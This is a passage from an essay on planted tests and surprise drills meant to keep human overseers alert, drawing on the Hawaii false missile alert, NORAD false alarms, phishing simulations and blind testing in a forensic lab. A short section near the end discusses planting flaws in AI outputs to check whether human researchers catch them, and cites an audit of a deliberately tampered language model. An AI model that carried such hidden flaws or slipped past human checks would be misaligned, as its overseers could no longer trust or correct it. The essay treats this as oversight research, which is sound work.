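One way around the problem is to make the automation fail in training but not during real work. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids*. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system using software that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. In training, some participants experienced rare software failures.

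The researchers then recorded how much information people looked up to verify each diagnosis before acting on it. Those who had experienced failures checked more, but the exposure did not completely remove the problem. When the software later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least.

The result concerns training, so it doesn't refute what Bainbridge said about live work, but it suggests that losing trust can be useful. People who have never seen a machine fail may trust it more than they should, as the drivers at Nottingham seem to have done after a week of trouble-free commuting. A few failures in a simulator can correct this without making the real machine less reliable.

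The experiment was small, though, and tested people soon after they had trained. An operator who works for a year with software that never fails could become complacent again. The failures would probably have to be repeated, much as pilots return to the simulator every six months.

### Brief returns to manual control

Bainbridge preferred regular periods of hands-on control, which require no fake failures. Control passes to the operator while the machine is working normally, so the operator has no new reason to distrust it. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a similar arrangement in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*.

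In a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions, participants had to steer and manage fuel while an automatic system handled the engines. They also had to notice when that system failed. Everyone was poor at noticing the failures during the first 40 minutes of automated operation.

In the middle of the second session, one group had to do the engine task by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly had to do this. The automation then resumed for the remaining 40 minutes. For the comparison groups, the task stayed automated throughout. The first two groups noticed significantly more failures after the manual period than before it.

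This result concerns how well people notice failures in the middle of a job, though the job was simulated. Dillmann's drivers had to respond to a visible hazard after driving manually for short periods. Together, the two experiments are reasonable evidence that manual control helps for the next quarter of an hour or more. Neither can show whether it would keep working if people did it every day for a year.

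The drawback is the time spent without automation, which was ten minutes out of 90 in this case. Asking only the poor monitors to take over would reduce that time, but there has to be a way to identify them. In the study, the simulated automation failed often enough to give everyone a score. A machine that fails once a year gives too few chances to score people, so its owner would have to plant some events to find out who needed the practice.

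## What happens when people mistake a test for a real event, or the reverse?

Planted events and surprise drills work best when people can't tell them from real events, but this also makes them dangerous. Someone may act on a simulation as if it were real, like a driver who swerves to avoid a deer that exists only on the head-up display. More convincing simulations make this more likely. People may also dismiss a real event as another test, especially if tests are frequent.

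### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning to take shelter from an incoming ballistic missile. It ended with "This is not a drill." More than a million residents and visitors were in danger of believing it, according to KSL's *Hawaii wasn't ready to handle missile threat alert*.

The alert began with a drill at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the findings of investigators at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. The midnight shift had already run the drill that night without trouble. Its supervisor decided to repeat it, unannounced, with the day shift during the 8 am changeover, because officers would find it hard to respond well then. The day supervisor thought only the outgoing officers would take part, and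 so wasn't there to supervise.

The midnight supervisor then rang the watch centre, pretended to be US Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle came from the script for a real alert and included "This is not a drill." Three officers heard it over a speakerphone. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote of hearing "This is not a drill" but not "exercise", and of believing the attack was real.

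The drill should have ended with a test message that never reached the public. But the software listed test alerts and live alerts in the same menu. After the officer chose the live alert, the software asked, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", the same question it asked before a test. The officer clicked yes, and nobody else had to approve the message.

It is still unclear whether the officer believed the attack was real or just picked the wrong item. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, though Wiley notes that the officer correctly remembered the misleading sentence. The state's own inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), reports colleagues' complaints that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before.

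The two explanations call for different remedies. A prompt identifying the message as a real missile alert might have stopped someone who had picked the wrong item, but not someone who thought a missile was coming. Requiring a second person's approval would help in both cases. *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), the FCC's testimony to a Senate committee, concludes that this requirement would have prevented the alert, because only one officer thought the attack was real.

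The checklist also mixed real and simulated actions. According to Oliveira, officers had to simulate sounding the siren, actually activate the alert system, and then simulate contacting the counties. "Actual" activation presumably meant sending a real test message, but the one step that could reach the public was listed among simulated ones.

### How often to run a risky drill

Officers had practised the checklist 26 times before the morning of Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018. They had run six missile drills in the previous eight days, far more than is normal for such agencies, according to West Hawaii Today's *Botched missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* (2018). The FCC concluded that frequent tests without proper safeguards had made a false alert more likely.

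Suppose an officer sends the live alert by mistake once in 500 drills. The chance of at least one false alert is then about 5 percent over 26 drills (1 − 0.998^26). An agency that ran six drills every eight days would run 274 a year, which would raise the chance to 42 percent. Practice should make a mistake less likely in each drill, but the error rate would have to fall a great deal to offset the extra drills. On a separate training system, officers could run all 274 drills without any risk to the public.

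Oliveira found that the agency had run three unannounced exercises in December 2017 with a written plan and an evaluation guide. Individual shifts were also running their own drills without either. The agency had replaced its alert software that month, and many officers thought their training on it was inadequate.

### Why the correction took 38 minutes

Staff in the watch centre realised what had happened within about a minute, when their own phones went off. They cancelled the alert at 8:12, which stopped further transmission but didn't tell anyone it was false. The agency announced on social media at 8:20 that there was no threat. A correction didn't go out over the alert system until 8:45, 38 minutes after the false alert.

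Staff spent much of this time deciding what to send and whether the agency could send it. They wrongly believed they had to consult FEMA, the federal emergency agency, about the type of message. Once they reached someone there, everyone agreed within 45 seconds.

The drill always stopped soon after the alert step, so officers had practised sending an alert many times but not withdrawing one. The checklist had no procedure for a false alert. Oliveira writes that the agency's planners had already identified the need for an "all clear" message, and that the delay would not have happened if someone had developed it in the previous two months.

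At 8:09, the midnight supervisor told county officials over a dedicated line that there was no missile threat and that "this is a drill". The second part was wrong, because the public had by then received a real alert, sent in error. Besides messages for a drill and for a real threat, people running a drill need one saying that a warning went out but is false.

### Test data on live warning screens

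Computer systems can also present a test as a real event. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a mass missile attack. According to the U.S. Space Force, a test of new warning software was meant to simulate a world war on an off-line backup system. The simulated attack somehow reached the live system.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, and adds that NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Ten fighters took off in response to the alarm, along with the plane from which the president would command US forces in a nuclear war, although the president wasn't on board.

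In a declassified memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter why the false alarm went no further. NORAD's staff couldn't tell at first that the attack was fake. But other command posts received data directly from the satellites and radars, and within a minute officers there had noticed contradictions. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, while the radars were working normally and had detected none. Officers judged the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm.

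Brown wrote that no US nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had a reason to reassure the president, but he wrote much sooner after the event. Kimball also writes that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at 3 am and came within a minute of calling the president. Recently declassified documents place this in June 1980, during a different false alarm from the one Kimball gives.

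The officers at NORAD had a second, independent source of information, which the officer in Hawaii lacked. Everyone in the Hawaiian watch centre heard the same recording. A driver who receives a takeover request can at least look at the road, but a clear road doesn't prove that the request is false, because the car may have a faulty sensor.

### The same mistake with better precautions

After the 1979 incident, NORAD required anyone connecting the test computer to the main system to warn everyone concerned first. It also built a separate test site for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the US government's auditors.

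Test data passed as real twice more in March 1980. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position on 6 March. Everyone taking part had received 72 hours' notice, lights at NORAD showed that a test was under way, and an open voice line connected the sites. Because of these precautions, the participants recognised the error immediately and no forces responded.

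The false alarms of June 1980 had a different cause. NORAD checked its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, so one wrong digit could make a test look like a real warning. A faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos, and bomber crews started their engines. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported to the Senate, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, that NORAD then switched to a line-check message that didn't mention missiles.

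### Drills on working hospital wards

Many hospitals run emergency drills on working wards, often unannounced, because these can reveal faults that a training room would not, such as missing equipment or an alarm that nobody can hear. But a team busy with a mannequin is slower to reach a real patient whose heart has stopped, and a practice drug left on a trolley could be given to a patient.

In 2014, clinics in the United States gave dozens of patients non-sterile saline made for training, and many of them fell ill. The clinics had obtained the bags through ordinary suppliers, not from a drill, but the case shows how easily people can mistake practice supplies for real ones. Sensible precautions are to label practice supplies clearly, count them before and after each drill, and agree in advance on what would cancel the drill. A ward that is short of staff or already dealing with an emergency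 is a bad place for a drill.

### When people stop believing real warnings

Hart and Goldwater were impressed by how well officers had recognised the false data in June 1980, but asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. Officers were used to alarms that came to nothing, and in 1979 had held 78 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". McGinnis warned that false alerts can also make the public less willing to trust real ones.

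Fake takeover requests could do this to drivers. If a driver has 1.5 real takeovers a year, as in the earlier example, and the car adds one fake request a week, only about one request in 36 would be real. A driver who realizes this might finish reading a paragraph before looking up.

A driver who stops to wonder whether a takeover request is a test could run out of time. In the experiment with a ten-second warning that Liang and colleagues reviewed, the slowest driver needed 6.7 seconds to take over. If that driver had hesitated for three seconds first, only 0.3 seconds would have been left. With a seven-second warning, the driver would have taken over 2.7 seconds too late.

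There is little direct evidence on how drivers respond to repeated fake requests. Liang and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Huang and Pitts warned that drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and decide not to respond. A driver who looks up and sees an empty road has no obvious reason to hurry. This could happen even without planted events, if a car designed to be cautious often requests a takeover that turns out to be unnecessary.

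One solution is to design tests so that the right response is the same as for a real request. Lundsgaard's merging test does this, so the driver has nothing to gain by working out whether a request is real. This approach doesn't work for a fake deer, because braking hard is right for a real deer and dangerous for a projected one. Fake requests are therefore safer than fake hazards, provided the car can keep driving if nobody responds.

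### Switching from a game to the road

A driver playing a game when a real takeover request arrives knows the game isn't real, but still has to stop thinking about it. Liang and colleagues describe an "attention time lag" before drivers take conscious control, caused by the old and new tasks competing for their attention.

Games that resemble driving could make it harder to switch to real driving. A player who sees brake lights in a racing game and then on the road has to stop responding to the first and start responding to the second. If the game appears on the windscreen, the game and the road may briefly overlap. The safest design would remove the whole game at once and announce the takeover with a sound that the game never uses. A paused game that stayed visible would give the driver something irrelevant to look at.

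### Safeguards

The best protection is to keep tests on a separate system. The FCC found that alert software commonly puts live alerts behind a different login or in a different application, and marks test screens with colours or watermarks. In a car, the software that displays fake hazards should be unable to steer or brake, and a steering wheel that doubles as a game controller should disconnect from the game before it reconnects to the car's steering.

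People also need a way to say that an event is real, and it works only if tests never use it. The FCC's final report advised agencies not to use "This is not a drill" in test messages, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error and poor safeguards* (2018). The report also recommended limiting who can write or change a drill message, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018). Such a limit might have stopped the midnight supervisor from playing that recording.

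This is difficult to copy in a car. If real requests have a special signal, drivers will learn to ignore any request without it, and the tests will be useless. If they sound the same as tests, the car needs another way to interrupt a test when a real problem arises. A spoken message such as "Real hazard, brake now" could do this, as long as drivers never have to wait for it before responding to an ordinary request.

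A test should also have a clear end. The cancellation in Hawaii sent no message to the public, and the FCC recommended sending corrections over the same system as the original alert. After a planted takeover request, the car should announce that the test is over and, most importantly, whether the driver or the automation is in control. Otherwise the driver could rely on automation that has already handed over control, and the test would cause a real emergency.

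Oliveira recommended ending drills during shift changes. The midnight supervisor was right that officers need practice at awkward moments, but they can get it on a training system. For the same reason, a car shouldn't run a test in heavy rain, in dense traffic or while another warning is active. Drivers would have to practise for those conditions in a simulator.

Hawaii now requires that supervisors be told about drills in advance and that two officers approve every alert and test. The drills can still surprise the people being trained. A driver alone in a car has no supervisor and no time to ask for a second opinion, so the car would have to check before each test that it could keep driving safely by itself, and cancel the test as soon as that changed.

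## When is it acceptable to test people without telling them?

A test can wrong the person who takes it even if it puts nobody in danger. A driver who puts down a book to respond to a fake takeover request loses a few minutes' rest, and may later learn that the car sent a poor score to an insurer. Whether the driver can fairly complain depends on what they knew and agreed to beforehand, and on what the testers do with the result.

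### What the person knows

| What the person knows | Example | What the person can agree to |
|---|---|---|
| The date of the test | An airline pilot's regular simulator check | This particular test |
| That tests occur, but not when | Fake weapons in airport X-ray images | A programme of tests, with limits on how often they come and who sees the results |
| Nothing about any tests | A pharmacist serving a researcher who poses as a customer | Nothing beforehand; the person can only object afterwards |
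| Something false: that a real task is a game | A gamer who unknowingly steers a real car | Nothing, because the person is mistaken about what they are doing |

Planted events work only if people can't predict when they will happen. A driver who knows that a fake takeover request will come at three o'clock will be ready then, but perhaps at no other time. However, a driver can know that the car sends about one fake request a month without knowing when the next will come.

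Hiding the whole programme would make it less useful. A driver who doesn't know about fake requests has no extra reason to stay alert, and would find out anyway the first time the car announced that a request had been a test.

Secrecy makes more sense when the only goal is to measure how well people normally work, because people often behave differently when they know someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect). But if the tests are permanent, the possibility of being tested becomes part of normal work, so the results still show how well people normally work. Testers need to hide the programme only if they want to know how people perform where nobody tests them.

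Two studies of German pharmacies sent students posing as customers to check the advice that staff gave. *Medication Recommendation, Counseling, and Pricing for Nasal Sprays in German Community Pharmacies* gave every pharmacy written notice in March 2020 that visits would take place that year, but did not say when they would happen or what the visitors would ask. *The Quality of Counselling for Oral Emergency Contraceptive Pills* told the pharmacies nothing until the study was over. The same university's ethics committee approved both studies.

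The letter can't have helped staff much, since nobody can keep up a special performance for ten months. If some pharmacies did, their customers got better advice during that time. The researchers describe the letter as a way to ensure informed consent, but that overstates its role, because it told pharmacies about the test without letting them opt out.

### Who can agree to a test

*Ethical considerations for mystery shopper studies of pharmaceutical sales* (Collins, Moles and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways to get permission for visits by fake patients. Researchers can ask each person, the person's employer or a professional body, or they can ask an ethics committee to waive consent. Asking fewer people saves time and money, but it takes the decision away from the staff being visited. Some researchers have not even sought an ethics committee's approval.

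An employer wants the results, so its consent is a weak substitute for its staff's. A trade union or professional body is better placed to negotiate limits on the tests. Even a worker's own signed consent means little if they would lose their job for refusing.

*Exploring the usability of simulated patient methodology in dental clinics*, a pilot survey in Western Australia, collected suggestions from dental staff on how to make covert tests acceptable. Several would tell staff about the programme but not when the tests would happen. One dentist thought the tests were ethical as long as staff knew to expect calls, even if they didn't know who the callers would be. A dental assistant suggested telling only the owner or practice manager.

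The buyer of a car could agree in the showroom to receive fake takeover requests, but that wouldn't cover a daughter who borrows the car at the weekend. The car would have to get each driver's consent, and leave the tests off for anyone who had not agreed. A useful agreement would state roughly how often tests come, though it wouldn't need to give dates. It would also state when the car will not run them, who sees the results and how to stop taking part.

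### Is a planted event a lie?

The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the value of the study justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research that is likely to cause physical pain or severe distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

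By this standard, an employer could rarely justify hiding the existence of a readiness programme, because telling staff about the tests and concealing only the dates is honest and works. Each fake still misleads someone briefly. The best defence is that people can agree in advance to be misled, as poker players do about bluffing. US federal research rules recognise this kind of agreement, exempting some brief, harmless experiments from full ethics review if participants have agreed that the researchers may mislead them about the study's purpose.

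People who never agreed to be tested have more reason to object. In *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior*, healthy students visited doctors and gave false accounts of their health. The researchers argued that the deception was justified because they kept the doctors' identities confidential, the risk to the doctors was minimal and the knowledge was valuable. The students had instructions to refuse treatment, and the researchers destroyed the list linking results to clinics. These precautions protected the doctors from most of the consequences, but the doctors still had no say in giving their time to people who weren't ill.

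Codes like these govern research. Most planted events are part of an employer's routine, and an ethics committee may never look at them.

### Fake emails at a health system

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, and many employers send their staff fake ones as practice. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health in California. Over eight months in 2023, the health system sent each of 19,789 employees about one fake email a month, using ten different messages. Those who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page, or an ordinary error page if they were in the control group.

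| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, across the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Across all ten emails, the training groups clicked an average of 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The difference is statistically significant but of little practical use, since an attacker may need only one click. If 30 percent of 19,789 people click on an email, that is about 5,900 clicks, and a reduction of 1.7 points would prevent about 340 of them.

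More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users formally completed the material. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to click on a later fake phishing email, but they may already have been more careful.

The control group received fake emails too, so the trial measured only the effect of the lesson and can't show whether expecting a fake made everyone more careful. Ho and colleagues mention a smaller experiment in which training worked no better than an email warning people of the consequences of failing again. Reminding people that tests exist may therefore help as much as the lesson that follows a test.

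Other studies have found conflicting results. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this kind of training could make people more likely to fall for later fakes. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that susceptibility fell by 52 percent within six to eight months when employees received immediate feedback, though its researchers say they could not fully rule out other explanations. In San Diego, the share of people who clicked ranged from under 2 percent to over 30 percent depending on the email, so a fall over time can mean that the later emails were easier to recognise. The randomised comparisons are stronger evidence, and they suggest that the benefit is small at best.

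The San Diego staff knew that tests took place but not when, and their employer assured them that the results would not affect their jobs. Both practices are reasonable models. The weak point was the treatment of the control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked and were not told afterwards that the email was fake. If they clicked as often as everyone else, about 2,200 people were left unaware that they had fallen for the kind of email criminals use to break in. A message at the end of the trial would have informed them without affecting the comparison.

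The university's ethics board ruled that the analysis was not human-subjects research, because the health system had already collected the data and removed the names. This was probably correct under the rules, but it means the board judged the use of the data and not the tests themselves.

### Stress and loss of trust

Even mild harm matters when the benefit is so small. Newfoundland and Labrador Health Services in Canada sent hundreds of employees a fake email offering paid leave, and its chief executive had to apologise, according to ITPro's *They risk damaging confidence*. The American newspaper company Tribune Publishing did worse when, after years of layoffs and pay cuts, it sent employees fake emails promising bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000.

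Staff need to recognise the cruel bait that criminals use, but an employer can teach this by showing them an example in a lesson, without making anyone believe for a minute that they can pay off a debt.

*What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, by Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues, mentions the Tribune case and cites research on people who clicked on a fake email, felt ashamed and did nothing. In a real attack, an employer wants people to report what happened quickly, because that can limit the damage. Tests don't always discourage reporting, though. Employees at the company that Lain and colleagues studied kept reporting suspicious emails over the long term.

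Schwab and colleagues asked 793 people in Britain to imagine that their company was planning a phishing test. Each person read one version of the plan and rated it from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 10 (fully acceptable).

| Feature of the plan | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| Employees consent beforehand | +0.9 |
| The fake email promises a pay rise | −0.5 |
| Anyone who clicks gets training | no significant effect |
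| Anyone who clicks has to attend an interview | −1.6 |
| Anyone who clicks loses their job | −3.4 |

Consent made testing more acceptable, but the threat of dismissal reduced acceptability by almost four times as much. An employer can't make a harsh programme acceptable just by asking people to sign a consent form. These ratings are opinions about an imaginary company. Many people chose ratings near one end of the scale or the other, so a plan with a middling average could still have strong opponents.

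A fake takeover request puts the driver through the stress of a sudden alarm. One defence is that a real takeover is far more stressful for someone out of practice, but this justifies the tests only if they improve readiness. A driver who is upset, ill or tired of the tests should be able to pause them without giving a reason.

### Results meant for training

An employer who promises never to act on test results may end up ignoring someone dangerous, such as a baggage screener who misses every fake bomb. Collins and colleagues raise the same problem for researchers who see a pharmacist do something unsafe. Reporting it could end the pharmacist's career, but keeping quiet could leave the public at risk. They advise researchers to decide what they will report and to whom, and to tell participants what they have decided.

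One failure is poor evidence that someone is dangerous. At a San Diego hospital, 56 percent of staff clicked on at least one fake email in eight months, but only 3.5 percent clicked on four or more. A rule that punished a single click would have punished most of them, including many who were just busy at the time.

Under a fairer rule, repeated failures would lead to extra training and then an announced test, and only the announced test could affect someone's job. The employer would write any exceptions into the agreement, such as an operator found asleep. People could then treat the hidden tests as practice, and the public would still have some protection from operators who can't do the work.

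Temple University's *Phishing tests dont need to be evil* (2021) repeats advice from the *Harvard Business Review* to test teams rather than individuals, embarrass nobody and reward success. Team results suit an office or a control room but are no help with a driver alone in a car, where the temptation to use individual scores is greatest. Lundsgaard's proposal to let scores raise insurance premiums would give the least ready drivers the most reason to refuse the tests.

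### Fake cases in a crime laboratory

Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for the city's police, has mixed fake cases into its analysts' real work. By 2018 it was aiming for fake cases to make up about 5 percent of the caseload. Analysts know about the practice but don't know which cases are fake. Most other laboratories use samples that analysts know are tests, which may overstate how accurate the laboratories are. In an American study from 1977, laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on ones they knew were tests.

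According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019), the centre had submitted 973 fake cases by the end of 2018, and analysts had finished 901. They recognised 51 of those 901 as fake, or about 6 percent. Some of the forms were too neat for a police officer to have filled in, so the staff who prepared them began writing with their non-dominant hand. One examiner correctly suspected a case was fake because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun before.

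An analyst who spots a fake gets a Starbucks gift card, while one who wrongly calls a real case fake pays a dollar, according to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026). The game keeps the tests friendly and helps the centre make better fakes, but it would be a bad idea in a car, where it could be dangerous for a driver to stop and wonder whether a request is real.

Analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, though an uncertain answer can count as satisfactory. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report on 51 fake cases in which examiners had to decide whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners made no false matches and never ruled out a true one. But in 40.3 percent of comparisons they answered "inconclusive", which the centre accepts when the marks are too poor to support a decision. The centre had deliberately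 included difficult evidence, so this rate may be higher than in real cases.

Examiners may also become more cautious when they recognise a test. *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich with the centre's head and others, reanalysed the Houston results. Examiners who realised a case was fake were 43.5 percent more likely to call a comparison inconclusive. Other researchers dispute the finding, and the journal's editor told Undark that he had opened an investigation into concerns about the paper. Only three of the 11 examiners had recognised fakes, and those fakes may have differed in quality from the rest. It would still be sensible to leave recognised tests out of people's scores.

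Failed tests can also expose faulty procedures. In one mock drugs case, a supervisor and an analyst both missed the ticked box for fingerprint work. The centre then added a third check, which will protect real cases better than a reprimand would have.

Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026) shows that the programme was still running in autumn 2025. This is good evidence that people can work for years alongside tests they know about but can't predict. The evidence that the tests make them more accurate is much weaker, because the centre has no comparison group working without the tests. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff, which is a considerable cost.

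### People who agreed to nothing

The person being tested can't consent on behalf of everyone else the test could affect. Staff at the Houston centre volunteer their own fingerprints and saliva for fake evidence, so their prints and DNA profiles could end up in national police databases. To prevent this, the centre limits fake fingerprint cases to offences for which examiners search only the local database, and it keeps the DNA profiles out of the national one. It also tells police officers that it is using their names on fake requests.

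Fake patients and emergency drills on hospital wards can take time from real patients. *Secret shopper studies* advises researchers who phone clinics to keep the calls short and never to book a real appointment that takes staff away from patients.

On the road, the bystanders are other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Nobody asks their permission before letting learners drive either, but people accept the extra risk because learners have to practise somewhere and have an instructor beside them. Planted takeovers could be defended in a similar way if they made the roads safer on balance.

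Take the earlier example of a driver with 1.5 real takeovers a year, and suppose the car adds 12 planted ones. Let *q* be the chance that a planted takeover causes a crash, and *d* the amount by which the practice reduces the chance of a crash in each real takeover. The tests prevent more crashes than they cause only if

12*q* < 1.5*d*, or *q* < *d*/8

If practice cut the risk in a real takeover from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, *d* would be 0.0005. Each planted takeover would then have to carry a risk below 1 in 16,000. A company should have to show that its tests are that safe before running them among people who never agreed to take part. Simulator practice puts none of those people at risk, so a test is worth running on the road only if it teaches something a simulator can't.

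### Testing the people who check AI research

Some AI developers hope to have AI systems do much of the research on making AI safe, with people checking the results. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, an essay about its author's own paper, discusses how to tell if this is going wrong. The paper proposed giving AI safety researchers faulty AI outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them, to see whether they noticed. If they missed fairly simple flaws, it would be unwise to expect them to catch subtler ones.

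The inference works only in that direction, since researchers who caught every simple flaw might still miss subtle ones. The author now writes that the plan "mostly doesn't work in its current form", but the essay doesn't explain why. The author is no longer working on it seriously but thinks a similar approach might be worth testing. Another option would be to assume that researchers are bad at finding flaws and start work on remedies.

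The essay names an experiment by Marks and colleagues as the closest attempt so far. Several teams examined a language model that the experimenters had tampered with. The teams knew something was wrong and had to find out what. This tests whether people can find a flaw when they look for one, but not whether they would start looking during ordinary work. The prevalence effect in baggage screening suggests that they would do worse if they expected nearly every output to be sound.

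A programme like Houston's would come closer to ordinary work. Researchers would agree that some outputs might contain planted flaws, and someone outside the team would keep a list of them. That person would have to reveal each flaw before anyone built on it or published it, because everyone who later relies on the research is a bystander to the test.

Scoring would be harder than in a crime laboratory, where the testers know which gun fired each bullet. Nobody knows all the flaws in a new piece of AI research, so a researcher who missed the planted error but reported a different one might have found something more important.

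### When the game is real

Planted events make people treat a fake as real, whereas the main character of *The Holy Driver* (Lee and Chen, 2022) treats real driving as a game. The story is a chapter of *AI 2041*, by the technologist Kai-Fu Lee and the novelist Chen Qiufan. Chamal, a talented young gamer from Sri Lanka, joins a mysterious Chinese project and soon tops its rankings in what seems to be a driving simulation. Some of the missions he is given are outlandish, such as an alien invasion, and others are disturbingly realistic, such as a terrorist attack that makes roads crumble. He gradually realises that the game is real and that lives depend on how he plays.

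A player who doesn't know he is controlling a real car may drive better because he isn't frightened, and if nobody else can control the car, the people in danger might prefer a calm gamer to a terrified one. But the player also lacks a good reason to be careful. If he thinks he can lose only points, he may try a gap that he would never risk with a family on board. He can't refuse the job or decide he is too tired for it, because he doesn't know he has one. If he learns a week later that he killed someone, a debriefing can't undo the harm.

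The project could have told its players that any session might be real. Even if only one session in a hundred was real, they would have had reason to drive carefully in all of them. This would have reversed the approach of the Houston programme, where analysts know that any case might be fake. Some players would have declined, as they were entitled to.

If Chamal caused a crash while he reasonably believed he was playing a game, most of the blame would fall on the people who misled him. Criminal law in many countries has a similar principle. Someone who gives a nurse poison labelled as medicine is guilty of the killing, and the unsuspecting nurse is an innocent agent. Once Chamal begins to suspect the truth, he has a reason to stop and ask, although the technicians, who have known all along, remain more responsible than he is.

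The same reasoning applies to a driver who swerves to avoid a projected deer and hits a cyclist. The driver did what a careful person would do on seeing a deer. The company chose to project the deer, so it should pay for the harm. It should pay even if the driver signed a consent form, because the cyclist didn't agree to the test.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and intervene or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't specify how often overseers should practise, and it doesn't require anyone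 to test their readiness, so an organisation might satisfy it with a single course.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported that month. The duties will have little direct effect on cars, which the Act leaves mostly to existing vehicle-safety law. The UN regulation on Level 3 motorway driving requires the car to keep checking that the driver is available to take over but doesn't require the driver to practise.

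The AI Act may have more effect on the tests themselves. It generally treats AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, and employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. AI software that scores operators on planted events would probably fall under this rule, so an employer could not keep the programme secret from them.

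EU data protection law already applies to test results that identify a person. Employers must normally explain what they collect and why. They can't collect results for training and then use them for an incompatible purpose, which makes it harder to dismiss people over practice scores. European regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to such monitoring, because the employer has power over them, so an employer usually needs a legal basis beyond a signed consent form.

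The European Court of Human Rights has also stressed notice. In Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017), it ruled in favour of a man whose employer had read his private messages, partly because the national courts had not established whether he knew about the monitoring in advance. In López Ribalda v. Spain (2019), it accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket whose managers reasonably suspected serious theft by staff. An employer running routine readiness tests has no such suspicion to justify secrecy.

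American law varies more from state to state. Since 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor email, telephone or internet use to notify new employees in writing that monitoring may occur at any time. Employers need not give the dates.
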